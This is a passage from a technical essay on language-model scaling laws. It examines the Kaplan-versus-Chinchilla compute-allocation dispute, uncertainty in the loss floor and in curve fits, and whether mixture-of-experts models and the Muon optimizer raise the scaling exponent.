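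### Two rules for dividing compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training takes about 6ND FLOPs for N parameters and D tokens, so choosing N determines D. In both studies, the best model size is a power of compute, N ∝ C^p, so the best amount of text grows as C^(1−p). The exponent p describes how to divide compute between model size and text, and is separate from the scaling exponent γ.

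Kaplan and colleagues found a p of 0.73. By that rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model 29 times as large but use only 3.5 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent at 0.50. By this rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

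### Why the two studies disagreed

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time. It used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two web-text datasets. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row removes the learning-rate decay.

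| Set-up | p on RefinedWeb | p on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune settings for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

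The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw estimate was 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update.

The largest error was that Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of a model's size and didn't count the computation in the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The omitted computation was about 10% of the total for the larger models in the experiment, but about 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore looked even smaller than they were, and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

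The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Many small models would have done best with less text, but had to train longer than was efficient to get past the warm-up. This inflated the apparent best amount of text at the low end of the curve, so that amount seemed to grow more slowly than it does. The fixed batch size of about 500,000 tokens also hurt small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

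Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, that Kaplan's team had not matched the learning rate decay to the length of each run. Matching it moved p only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 with no decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the discrepancy with algebra. They used Chinchilla's fitted law to simulate models in Kaplan's size range and left the vocabulary table out of the parameter count. The simulated data gave a p of 0.74 to 0.78, although the law itself implied about 0.5. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave a p of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary table.

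The scaling exponent γ has the same problem. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057 for the fall in loss with compute, while the Chinchilla data give 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the fit. Kaplan's formula omitted the irreducible loss E. When Pearce and Song fitted that formula to their simulated small models, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the threefold difference in the exponent thus came from the size of the models, the way of counting parameters and the omission of E.

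### Errors in Chinchilla's own fits

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their rule in three ways, and the third gave a different result from the other two. In the third, they fitted the formula with separate terms for model size and data, whose exponents α and β determine both γ and p = β/(α+β).

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. It excluded five runs that used very little text for their model size.

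| Quantity | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Allocation exponent p | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Scaling exponent γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. The early stop also made the reported range for p too narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. Hoffmann's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

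The original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit is consistent with both 20 and the results of their other two methods. Their practical rule therefore still held, although the published formula behind it was inaccurate.

The last row of the table matters most for the exponent criterion. Refitting the same runs raised γ by 15%, more than three times the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured for six years of refinements to the transformer. Including the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside raises the floor to 1.89 and γ to about 0.196. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, left out the runs with too little text and fixed α and β at one third on theoretical grounds, which makes γ one sixth, or 0.167. The resulting curve also fits the Chinchilla data well.

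Hoffmann's second method also has a flaw. It trains models of several sizes at each level of compute, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the lowest point as the best size. The true curve is lopsided unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point lies slightly to one side of the true optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens even with noise-free simulated data. If the sizes are centred on the true optimum, the method estimates p correctly, but every estimate of the best size is off by the same factor.

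Czech and colleagues then examined the data that Meta used to plan its largest Llama 3 model. The parabola method gave a figure for training text about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula did. Using that figure would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. The waste is small for so large an error because the loss hardly changes near the best split. Further away, the waste rises steeply.

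### A growing gain under an unchanged law

Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's rule agree at one level of compute and diverge on either side of it. To measure the effect, Gundlach and colleagues assumed Chinchilla's formula was correct, calculated the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and then calculated how much compute a run that followed Chinchilla's rule would need to reach the same loss. The first column of gains below comes from their equation, which uses the original Chinchilla constants. The second uses the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues instead.

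| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOPs) | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10^18 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 7.8 |
| 10^26 | 130 | 39 |

At 10^24 FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens of text, while the refitted formula gives 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. Kaplan's model has too little text for its size, so the data term makes up most of its reducible loss. Under Kaplan's rule, text grows as C^0.27, so with β at 0.28 the data term falls only as C^(−0.076), whereas the whole reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154) with the best split between parameters and tokens.

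Gundlach and colleagues say this gain depends on scale but is not a change of exponent, because the loss under Kaplan's rule does not follow a single power law. At very large scale, however, the loss approaches a power law with half the exponent of the best split. Calculated with the original constants, the gain more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^22 FLOPs, so it grows faster than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

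The historical saving was smaller than the table suggests. Gopher and Chinchilla each used about 6×10^23 FLOPs, for which Kaplan's rule prescribes roughly 800 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Gopher had. With the refitted constants, the gain would be 6.6-fold over a model that strictly followed the rule, but it was only about 1.9-fold over Gopher's actual split. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers followed either rule. They put the gain at 3.7-fold for 2023 compute levels, a small part of the total progress they estimate.

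By correcting this mistake, Hoffmann and colleagues learned something true and useful about language models, and it changed how companies train them. Whether that counts as an insight depends on how the word is used, but it was not a new idea about how intelligence works, in Christiano's sense. If anyone had chosen the right model size in 2020, the same network trained on the same text would have reached the same loss.

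The exponent criterion can exclude this case by requiring that both methods divide compute optimally. The old and new curves are then identical, and the gain disappears. The rule is reasonable because the scaling law describes compute-optimal models, but researchers can apply it only if they know the best division. In 2021, Kaplan's rule was the best available estimate, and a careful researcher would have used it for the baseline. A growing gain measured today could come from a similar undiscovered mistake, which is also the main doubt about the LSTM's exponent. Poor settings can also hide a real change in slope, as later experiments with growing models suggest.

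A worse method can also have a steeper curve. Between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOPs, the reducible loss falls with an average exponent of 0.18 under Kaplan's rule, compared with 0.154 under the best split. The loss under Kaplan's rule falls faster because it starts higher and is catching up. A researcher who compared the two rules on a scaling ladder over that range and chose the one with the higher exponent would have picked the worse one.

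### The unknown floor

Even with perfect training runs, a researcher has to estimate the irreducible loss E, because no one can measure it directly. Suppose that a model has a true loss of 3.20 at 10^18 FLOPs and 2.646 at 10^20. For any assumed floor, the scaling exponent follows from the two reducible losses:

γ = log10((3.20 − E)/(2.646 − E))/2

The table gives the result for three plausible floors, together with the loss that each fitted curve predicts elsewhere.

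| Assumed floor | Exponent | Loss at 10^19 | Loss at 10^22 | Loss at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.086 | 2.896 | 2.27 | 1.85 |
| 1.7 | 0.100 | 2.891 | 2.30 | 1.94 |
| 1.9 | 0.121 | 2.885 | 2.33 | 2.04 |

All three curves pass through both measurements and differ by only about 0.01 halfway between them, yet their exponents vary by 40%. The curve with the highest exponent also predicts the worst loss at 10^26 FLOPs because its floor is higher, so an exponent means little unless the floor is reported with it.

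These floors are plausible. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for various collections of web text. When they fitted the floor as a free parameter, they got about 1.9 for both transformers and the LSTM. Using other floors between 1.6 and 2.2 changed their exponents relatively little, because their models were so small that the losses were far above any plausible floor.

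Comparing the compute two methods need to reach the same loss avoids the problem, because models with equal loss have equal reducible loss, whatever the floor is. Suppose a new method also reaches 3.20 at 10^18 FLOPs but reaches 2.60 at 10^20, where the old method reached 2.646. The new method must then reach 2.646 with somewhat less compute than the old one. With floors of 1.5 to 1.9, the estimated gain at that loss is between 1.54 and 1.61. The small spread comes only from interpolating between two distant measurements, and more runs near 2.646 would remove it. A researcher can repeat the comparison at several levels of loss to see whether the gain rises, without estimating E.

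This stops working beyond the measured range. Nobody has measured either method's loss at 10^26 FLOPs, so the comparison there depends on two fitted curves and their floors. If both methods share a floor, its exact value matters fairly little, and the gain in this example is between 5.7 and 6.6. But if a researcher fits each floor separately, the result can be anywhere from a large gain to a large loss. With a floor of 1.7 for the old method and 1.5 for the new one, the gain is about 58. If the new method's floor is 1.9 instead, the new method needs about 3,000 times more compute than the old one. Both versions of the new curve pass exactly through the new method's two measurements.

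The assumption of a shared floor is therefore essential. It is plausible when two networks are trained and tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, but unsafe when their training data differ.

### Different curves through the same points

The ambiguity remains even with the dozens of measurements in a real scaling ladder. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined how many different curves fit a ladder about equally well. The usual fitting program starts from a grid of guesses, adjusts each one until no small change improves the fit, and returns the best result, without showing whether a very different curve would have fit nearly as well.

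Mlodozeniec and Frei use a program that divides the range of possible parameter values into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any curve in each box could have. It discards the boxes where this error is larger than that of the best curve found so far, and splits the rest into smaller boxes. This gives a guaranteed limit on how much better any undiscovered curve could fit. A variant finds the highest and lowest predictions among all curves whose error is close to the minimum.

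In a simulated example, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible, but at 300 times the largest compute in the ladder, they differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four real ladders, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one returned by the usual method. The compute needed for a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the curve.

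Part of the spread on the real ladders comes from poor fitting, because the usual method's error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. A better fitting program would rule out some of the curves. The ranges are also not confidence intervals, because they count every curve that fits well enough equally and ignore random variation between training runs, which could make the true uncertainty larger.

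They also apply to the forecast for a single method. When two methods share the same data, loss floor and scaling ladder, some of the error cancels in the comparison, as in the example above. Even so, a factor of 14 is larger than most of the gains researchers argue about. The steeper curve in the earlier example gave a gain of 3.6 times, which is too small for an ordinary scaling ladder to establish so far beyond its range.

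The floor is harder to determine when the runs cover a narrower range of compute. In the floor example, the measurements were a factor of 100 apart in compute, and the curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.9 differed by about 0.01 in the middle. If the measurements are only a factor of ten apart, from 10^19 to 10^20, the difference shrinks to 0.003. A few very precise runs over a short range can therefore give a small statistical error for γ while leaving the floor almost undetermined.

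The best protection against a misleading fit is to train a larger model and check the forecast. Porian and colleagues predicted the loss at about three times the largest compute in their fit, and a model with 901 million parameters matched the predicted trend. Chen and colleagues' forecast passed a similar test at eight times their largest fitted compute. Careful fits can therefore work somewhat beyond their data, but these tests fall far short of a frontier training run, which uses thousands of times or more the compute of most academic series of models.

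Porian and colleagues also found that the power law extrapolated well only after they had tuned the settings for every model size. They suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings, which gives researchers a way to spot a bad baseline before they compare slopes.

### Curves whose slope changes

So far, the examples have assumed that one power law holds at every scale. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed a more general formula, the broken neural scaling law, for curves that change slope. With a single break, it gives the reducible loss as

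A(C/C0)^(−γ1) · (1 + (C/Cb)^(1/f))^(−f(γ2 − γ1))

The curve has exponent γ1 well below the break at Cb, where the second factor is almost 1, and exponent γ2 well above it. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds another factor of the same kind, so the formula can describe curves with several bends, including some that temporarily rise.

This flexibility makes the fit more ambiguous, because every break adds three numbers to estimate. And if all the measurements lie well below a sharp break, the second factor is 1 for each of them, so no fitting method can use them to determine where the break is or what slope follows it.

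The Kaplan dispute involves a break of this kind. Pearce and Song show that when the vocabulary table is left out of the parameter count, the relation between compute and the best model size is not a power law. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, its slope is about 0.76 for very small models and 0.51 for very large ones. The slope changes around 10 million parameters, where the vocabulary table is as large as the rest of the model. Any short stretch of the curve looks straight on logarithmic axes, and Kaplan and colleagues fitted their line to a range in which the slope was still changing.

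A break complicates the exponent criterion in two ways. First, a new method may seem to steepen the curve because the researcher measured it mostly above a break and the old method mostly below. Second, both methods may have the same slopes on either side of the break but reach it at different levels of compute. The new method's gain over the old then changes during the transition and settles at a new constant. A researcher whose ladder covers only the transition would see a growing gain and might expect it to keep growing.

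Some advantages shrink with scale instead. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in their smallest runs, but made little difference in the largest. A warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens is too long for a model that should see only one billion in total, but negligible for a model that sees a trillion. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, became more useful as compute grew and appeared to make the loss fall faster.

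Under the exponent criterion, the better warm-up would count as a step backwards, since it lowers the small end of the curve and so flattens it. The decay schedule, which is ordinary engineering, would look like a fundamental insight. Gundlach and colleagues found negligible differences between common decay schedules, but Porian and colleagues compared decay with a constant learning rate, a weaker baseline.

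Chen and colleagues point out that techniques which help small models can stop helping at larger scale, so a gain at one size proves little. The trend in a gain can also mislead. In Gundlach and colleagues' equation, the compute advantage of Chinchilla's rule over Kaplan's falls from a factor of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOPs to almost exactly 1 at 10^19. Extending that trend in a straight line on logarithmic axes would predict that Kaplan's rule needs only a fifth as much compute as Chinchilla's by 10^24 FLOPs, but the equation gives Chinchilla's rule an 18-fold advantage there.

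## Mixture-of-experts models and the Muon optimizer: fixed or growing gains?

Growing gains also appear in improvements that few people would call a new paradigm. Mixture-of-experts has become a dominant design for large language models. Researchers have already used Muon, a newer method for updating a model's parameters during training, to train models with a trillion parameters. The best evidence suggests that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, at about the rate a 10% increase in the scaling exponent would produce. Muon's advantage seems to stay near 1.4-fold when researchers adjust its settings correctly for larger models, and shrinks when they don't.

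### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Each layer of a transformer contains attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters and do most of the arithmetic. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all of them. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of these networks with sets of parallel networks called experts, and adds a small router to each set. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, whose outputs are then added together. The router and the experts are trained together, usually with an extra penalty that stops the router from sending every token to the same few experts.

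A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones used to process a single token, determine how much compute training takes. For example, Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 384 experts in a layer. It uses 12 of them to process each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 17.5 billion parameters in total, but only 0.85 billion are active.

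Mixture-of-experts models are older than the transformer. Researchers described them in 1991, and in 2017 Shazeer and colleagues placed a layer of experts between LSTM layers.

### Four estimates of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models need half as much training compute as dense ones at every scale. They did not measure this because such models are hard to run at the small sizes they used. They took the factor of 2 as an upper limit from earlier comparisons, one of which concerned image models, and noted that newer ways of scaling up the number of experts might make the gain depend on compute.

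Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, found a gain that shrinks. They trained 168 models at DeepMind with up to 512 experts per layer and three kinds of router. Leaving aside a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their formula for the loss L is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Here N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. The constant c was positive for all three routers, so extra experts help less as the model grows. The benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters with the best router and at about 85 billion with the other two.

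Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, came to the opposite conclusion from more than 100 training runs, finding that the gain grows with compute. They estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOPs, rising to more than 40-fold above 10^25. Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also found a growing gain, but a smaller one. They trained over 300 models and estimated a gain of just over 7-fold at 10^22 FLOPs for a design that activates 3.1% of its experts.

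These figures apply to different amounts of compute. The table compares them at the same amounts, using each team's published formula and constants.

| Compute for the mixture-of-experts model (FLOPs) | Gundlach and colleagues | Clark and colleagues (64 experts, best router) | Krajewski and colleagues | Tian and colleagues (3.1% active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2 | 6.5 | 17 | 3.6 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 4.4 | 18 | 4.6 |
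| 10^21 | 2 | 3.0 | 20 | 5.7 |
| 10^22 | 2 | 2.1 | 21 | 7.2 |

Clark's and Tian's teams report nearly the same gain at 10^20 FLOPs and differ only about the trend. Krajewski's team agrees with Tian's about the direction of the trend but not about the size of the gain. Forethought cites the 7-fold and 20-fold estimates together as evidence that the true gain exceeds 2, but the 7-fold estimate applies at 100 times as much compute as the 20-fold one. At equal compute, the two estimates differ by a factor of about four.

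The 40-fold figure is the least reliable. Krajewski and colleagues' published constants give only a 28-fold gain at 5×10^25 FLOPs. Rounding may explain some of the difference, because the constants imply compute exponents of 0.0645 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.0632 for dense ones, and when two curves are this close to parallel, small changes in the constants matter. Both curves also use an irreducible loss of 0.47, whereas Gundlach and colleagues list estimates of 1.68 to 2.01 for web text. At 5×10^25 FLOPs, the mixture-of-experts curve predicts a loss of 1.37, which is below all of those estimates. Different text or a different tokenizer could explain part of that, but 5×10^25 FLOPs is probably well beyond the range where the curve can be trusted.

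Tian and colleagues checked their forecast with a larger pair of models. They trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, and the final losses differed by less than 0.01. Ling-mini-beta scored slightly higher on average across many tests (45.5 against 44.0), but much lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). The result supports a roughly sevenfold gain at that scale. One pair of models isn't enough to confirm that the gain keeps growing, and the evidence for growth comes from runs of up to 3×10^20 FLOPs.

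### Why the estimates differ

The most likely reason Clark and colleagues found a shrinking gain is that they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of its size. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that amount suits a dense model with 6.5 billion parameters. A model with 937 billion active parameters would get only about one token for every seven active parameters. Tian and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more text than dense models. At 10^22 FLOPs, they estimate that the best amount is about 320 billion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model and 180 billion for a dense one. Training on a fixed 130 billion tokens would therefore hold back large mixture-of-experts models more than large dense ones. Clark's team had warned that the crossover point depends heavily on the number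 of tokens and should rise with longer training.

Krajewski and colleagues give the same explanation, but their fit does not reproduce the effect. The fit has separate terms for model size and training text, and the text term is smaller for mixture-of-experts models once training exceeds about 1,300 tokens. With the fitted constants, the gain would grow with model size even if text were fixed at 130 billion tokens. The explanation may still be right, because the dense model in the Ant Group pair learned faster at first and Ling-mini-beta caught up later. A direct test would be to repeat the DeepMind experiment with more text for larger models.

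Other differences affect the size of the gain:

- **Size of the experts.** Clark's team used experts as large as the feed-forward network they replaced. Krajewski's team split them into as many as 16 smaller ones and sent each token to correspondingly more of them, which gives the router more combinations to choose from. By their constants, splitting experts into 16 saves about half the compute, before the cost of extra routing.
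- **Share of active experts.** Krajewski's models activated one expert in 64, while the basic design at Ant Group activated two in 64 plus a shared one. This explains little of the gap. Putting a share of 1/64 into Tian's formula raises the gain at 10^20 FLOPs only from 4.6 to 5.5.
- **Training settings.** Tian's team tuned the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. They report that Krajewski's team used the same settings throughout, which could have favoured one design.

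Tuning may not fully explain the gap. With an exponent of 0.063, a fourfold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of about 8% in reducible loss, which would be a large effect for settings alone. Tian and colleagues tuned both designs and tested a forecast, so their estimates deserve more weight, but nobody has fully explained why the earlier gain was so much larger.

Tian's formula also suggests why a constant 2-fold efficiency gain could have seemed reasonable to researchers who compared small models. Extended below the measured range, the formula gives a gain of about 1.8-fold at 10^16 FLOPs and 2.3-fold at 10^17.

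### Mixture-of-experts models and the exponent criterion

In Tian's formula, the gain grows by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute when 3.1% of experts are active. A scaling exponent about 10% higher than the dense model's would have the same effect. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's exponent was almost 40% higher than the LSTM's, and six years of refinements to the transformer raised it by less than 5%. If Tian's trend holds, mixture-of-experts models meet the exponent criterion, even though they are still transformers that developers scale by pretraining on text.

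A defender of the criterion could reply that this result is correct, because sparse activation separates how much a model can store from how much arithmetic it does per token, which is arguably a deep idea. But the idea dates from 1991, and its classification under the criterion has changed with the experiments. It would have counted as a step backwards based on the best study available in 2022, but as an insight based on a 2024 study that varied the length of training and used smaller experts.

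If the threshold were higher, so that an insight had to raise the exponent by more than, say, 20%, the transformer would qualify but mixture-of-experts models wouldn't. However, the measurements don't justify choosing 20%, and anyone who picks it is mainly using the criterion to confirm a judgment they had already made.

The slope also depends on the model's sparsity. By Tian's formula, the gain grows by 20% per tenfold increase in compute when 7.8% of experts are active and by 33% when 0.8% are. A developer who adds experts as compute grows would see an even faster rise, because the larger models would also be sparser. Anyone applying the exponent criterion therefore has to specify what stays fixed as compute grows. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also sets out the conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the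 constants instead of the exponents.

All these gains are in FLOPs, which don't account for memory or communication time. Ling-mini-beta needs nearly three times as much memory for its parameters as the dense model it matched. Sending tokens to experts on different chips also takes time, so the saving in money or hours can be smaller than the saving in FLOPs.

### How Muon differs from AdamW

An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's parameters during training. After each batch of text, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. The simplest rule, gradient descent, moves every parameter a small step against its gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies this rule to one batch at a time.

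AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, adjusts the step for each parameter separately:

w_new = w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v enlarges the steps for parameters with consistently small gradients. The learning rate is η, ε prevents division by zero, and the last term, weight decay, pulls each parameter slightly towards zero.

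Muon instead treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix, a table of numbers that transforms one list of numbers into another. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣV^T, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ gives the strength of each. Muon removes the strengths and takes the step

ΔW = −η · UV^T

Suppose a gradient has one direction of strength 10 and another of strength 0.1. Gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first as in the second, while Muon moves equally far in both. AdamW can even out differences between individual entries of the matrix, but a direction usually involves many entries, so AdamW corrects the imbalance only partly. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates their product with a few matrix multiplications. Related optimizers such as Shampoo and SOAP also work with whole matrices, and good implementations add less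 than 10% overhead to a training step.

### Does Muon's gain survive in larger models?

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many inventors had claimed that their optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen's team found that raising AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe could alone double the training speed of a small model. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP were about 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

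If that decline continued as a power law, Muon would be worse than AdamW by the exponent criterion and would fall behind it with roughly ten times more compute.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the decline came from poor settings in the larger models. Researchers usually tune settings on small models and use a rule to adapt them for large ones. For AdamW, the best learning rate for a layer's matrix is inversely proportional to the layer's width. For Muon, it depends on the layer's ratio of outputs to inputs, which stays the same when both grow by the same factor. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon therefore makes the learning rate ten times too low in a model ten times wider.

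Qiu's team derived such rules for several optimizers and tested them on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the correct rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a lead of about 1.4-fold over AdamW. When the team did not scale the settings, the lead shrank quickly as the models grew. Qiu's team reports that Liu and colleagues had earlier found an equally steady 2-fold gain for Muon on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

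These results are fairly compatible. Wen and colleagues searched for good settings directly in models with up to 520 million parameters, but extrapolated them for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, where the gain was smallest. They also trained on up to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the 1.1-fold figure comes from the longest runs. At that length SOAP overtook Muon, so the amount of text may explain part of the decline. A weaker AdamW baseline may explain part of the 2-fold gain.

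Qiu and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a 40% change in compute, so a tuning error that changes loss by 2% would be about as large as Muon's entire advantage. Their models also cover only a 50-fold range of compute, if training text grows with model size, which is too narrow to rule out a slight change in slope. At least one developer trusted a variant of Muon at much larger scale, using it to train the large Chinese model Kimi K2, but that was not a controlled comparison.

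Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern with older optimizers. In their small transformers, AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as SGD, and the two scaling curves had nearly the same slope. But SGD was less stable, and its curve had a slight bend early on.

### A simplified model in which the optimizer changes the exponent

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, report a much larger effect. Changing the optimizer in a simplified regression model raised the scaling exponent from about 0.12 to 0.31. The model converts a list of numbers into N fixed random features and learns only how to weight them to predict an output. The exponent describes how fast the error falls as N grows, so it measures scaling with model size, not compute.

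The variance of the inputs along the i-th direction is proportional to i^−(1+s), so it declines faster when s is larger. Ramani and Jain consider an s of about 1 typical of language. They replaced each optimizer with a simplified mathematical version, and the table gives the exponents they measured for three values of s.

| Optimizer | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.296 | 0.118 | 0.014 |
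| Stand-in for AdamW | 0.302 | 0.163 | 0.052 |
| Stand-in for Muon | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.221 |
| Full natural gradient | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

The main comparison is between gradient descent and the full natural gradient, which corrects for all the differences in variance at once. Companies use neither to train language models, so it is fairer to compare the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon. Their exponents are 0.16 and 0.31, which is still a large difference.

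The cause is easy to follow in the equations. Gradient descent learns a direction at a speed proportional to its variance, and the direction with the most variance limits how large a step it can safely take. With the step size in the experiment, the share of direction i that it has learned after T steps is about

1 − (1 − 1.5λ_i/λ_1)^T

where λ_i is the variance of direction i. When s is 1, the 100th direction has 1/10,000 of the variance of the first, and gradient descent has learned about 26% of it after 2,000 steps. The stand-in for Muon replaces the ratio of variances with its square root, 1/100, and has learned practically all of it. For the 1,000th direction, the shares are 0.3% and 95%. A larger model can represent more of these weak directions, but gradient descent barely uses them.

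The exponents therefore depend on stopping after 2,000 steps at every model size. With enough steps, gradient descent and the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon would all approach the same solution, and their exponents would converge. Ramani and Jain found that at the largest model size, with s at 1, gradient descent's error was still 86% above the best achievable. Real training also stops early, as they point out, but developers train larger language models for longer. The fixed number of steps may therefore exaggerate the change in slope, much as a fixed amount of text probably distorted the DeepMind estimate for mixture-of-experts models.

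Unlike the regression model, language models also learn their own features during training, which may reduce the imbalance that Muon corrects. They have many layers, while the regression model trains only one. The stand-in for Muon also leaves out Muon's running average of past gradients.

Measurements on real language models are the strongest reason for doubt. If exponents of 0.16 and 0.31 applied to these models, Muon's parameter advantage would grow about sixfold between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues found a roughly constant gain in compute over that range, and Wen and colleagues found a declining gain over a similar range. Ramani and Jain themselves think the change in exponent probably fades at larger scale, possibly to zero.

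Current evidence suggests that Muon is an engineering improvement under the exponent criterion, not a new paradigm, which matches how it is usually seen. This conclusion depends on the learning rate, because Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow if researchers transfer its settings poorly to larger models. The regression experiment also shows that an update rule can change a scaling exponent with the same network and data, at least when training stops early.

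Ramani and Jain propose to settle the question by training transformers of four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with both optimizers. They would train on ordinary web text and on a version altered to reduce the differences in variance. If their explanation is right, Muon's advantage should be smaller on the altered text. They estimate that the experiment would take 4×10^19 FLOPs, but by the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, a single run of the largest model would take 2×10^20. All 16 runs would take about 10^21 FLOPs, which is still a ten-thousandth of the compute used in a modern pretraining run.

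## Growing a model during training: a small design change with a steeper curve

The inventors of mixture-of-experts models and Muon wanted to save compute, and researchers measured their scaling slopes afterwards. Chen and colleagues, at New York University and the AI lab Q Labs, instead looked for changes to the transformer that would raise the scaling exponent. In September 2026 they reported two such changes, an extra step between groups of layers and the addition of layers partway through training. At 10^18 FLOPs, a standard transformer needs 1.30 times as much compute to match a model with both changes, and at 10^20 it needs 1.55 times as much.

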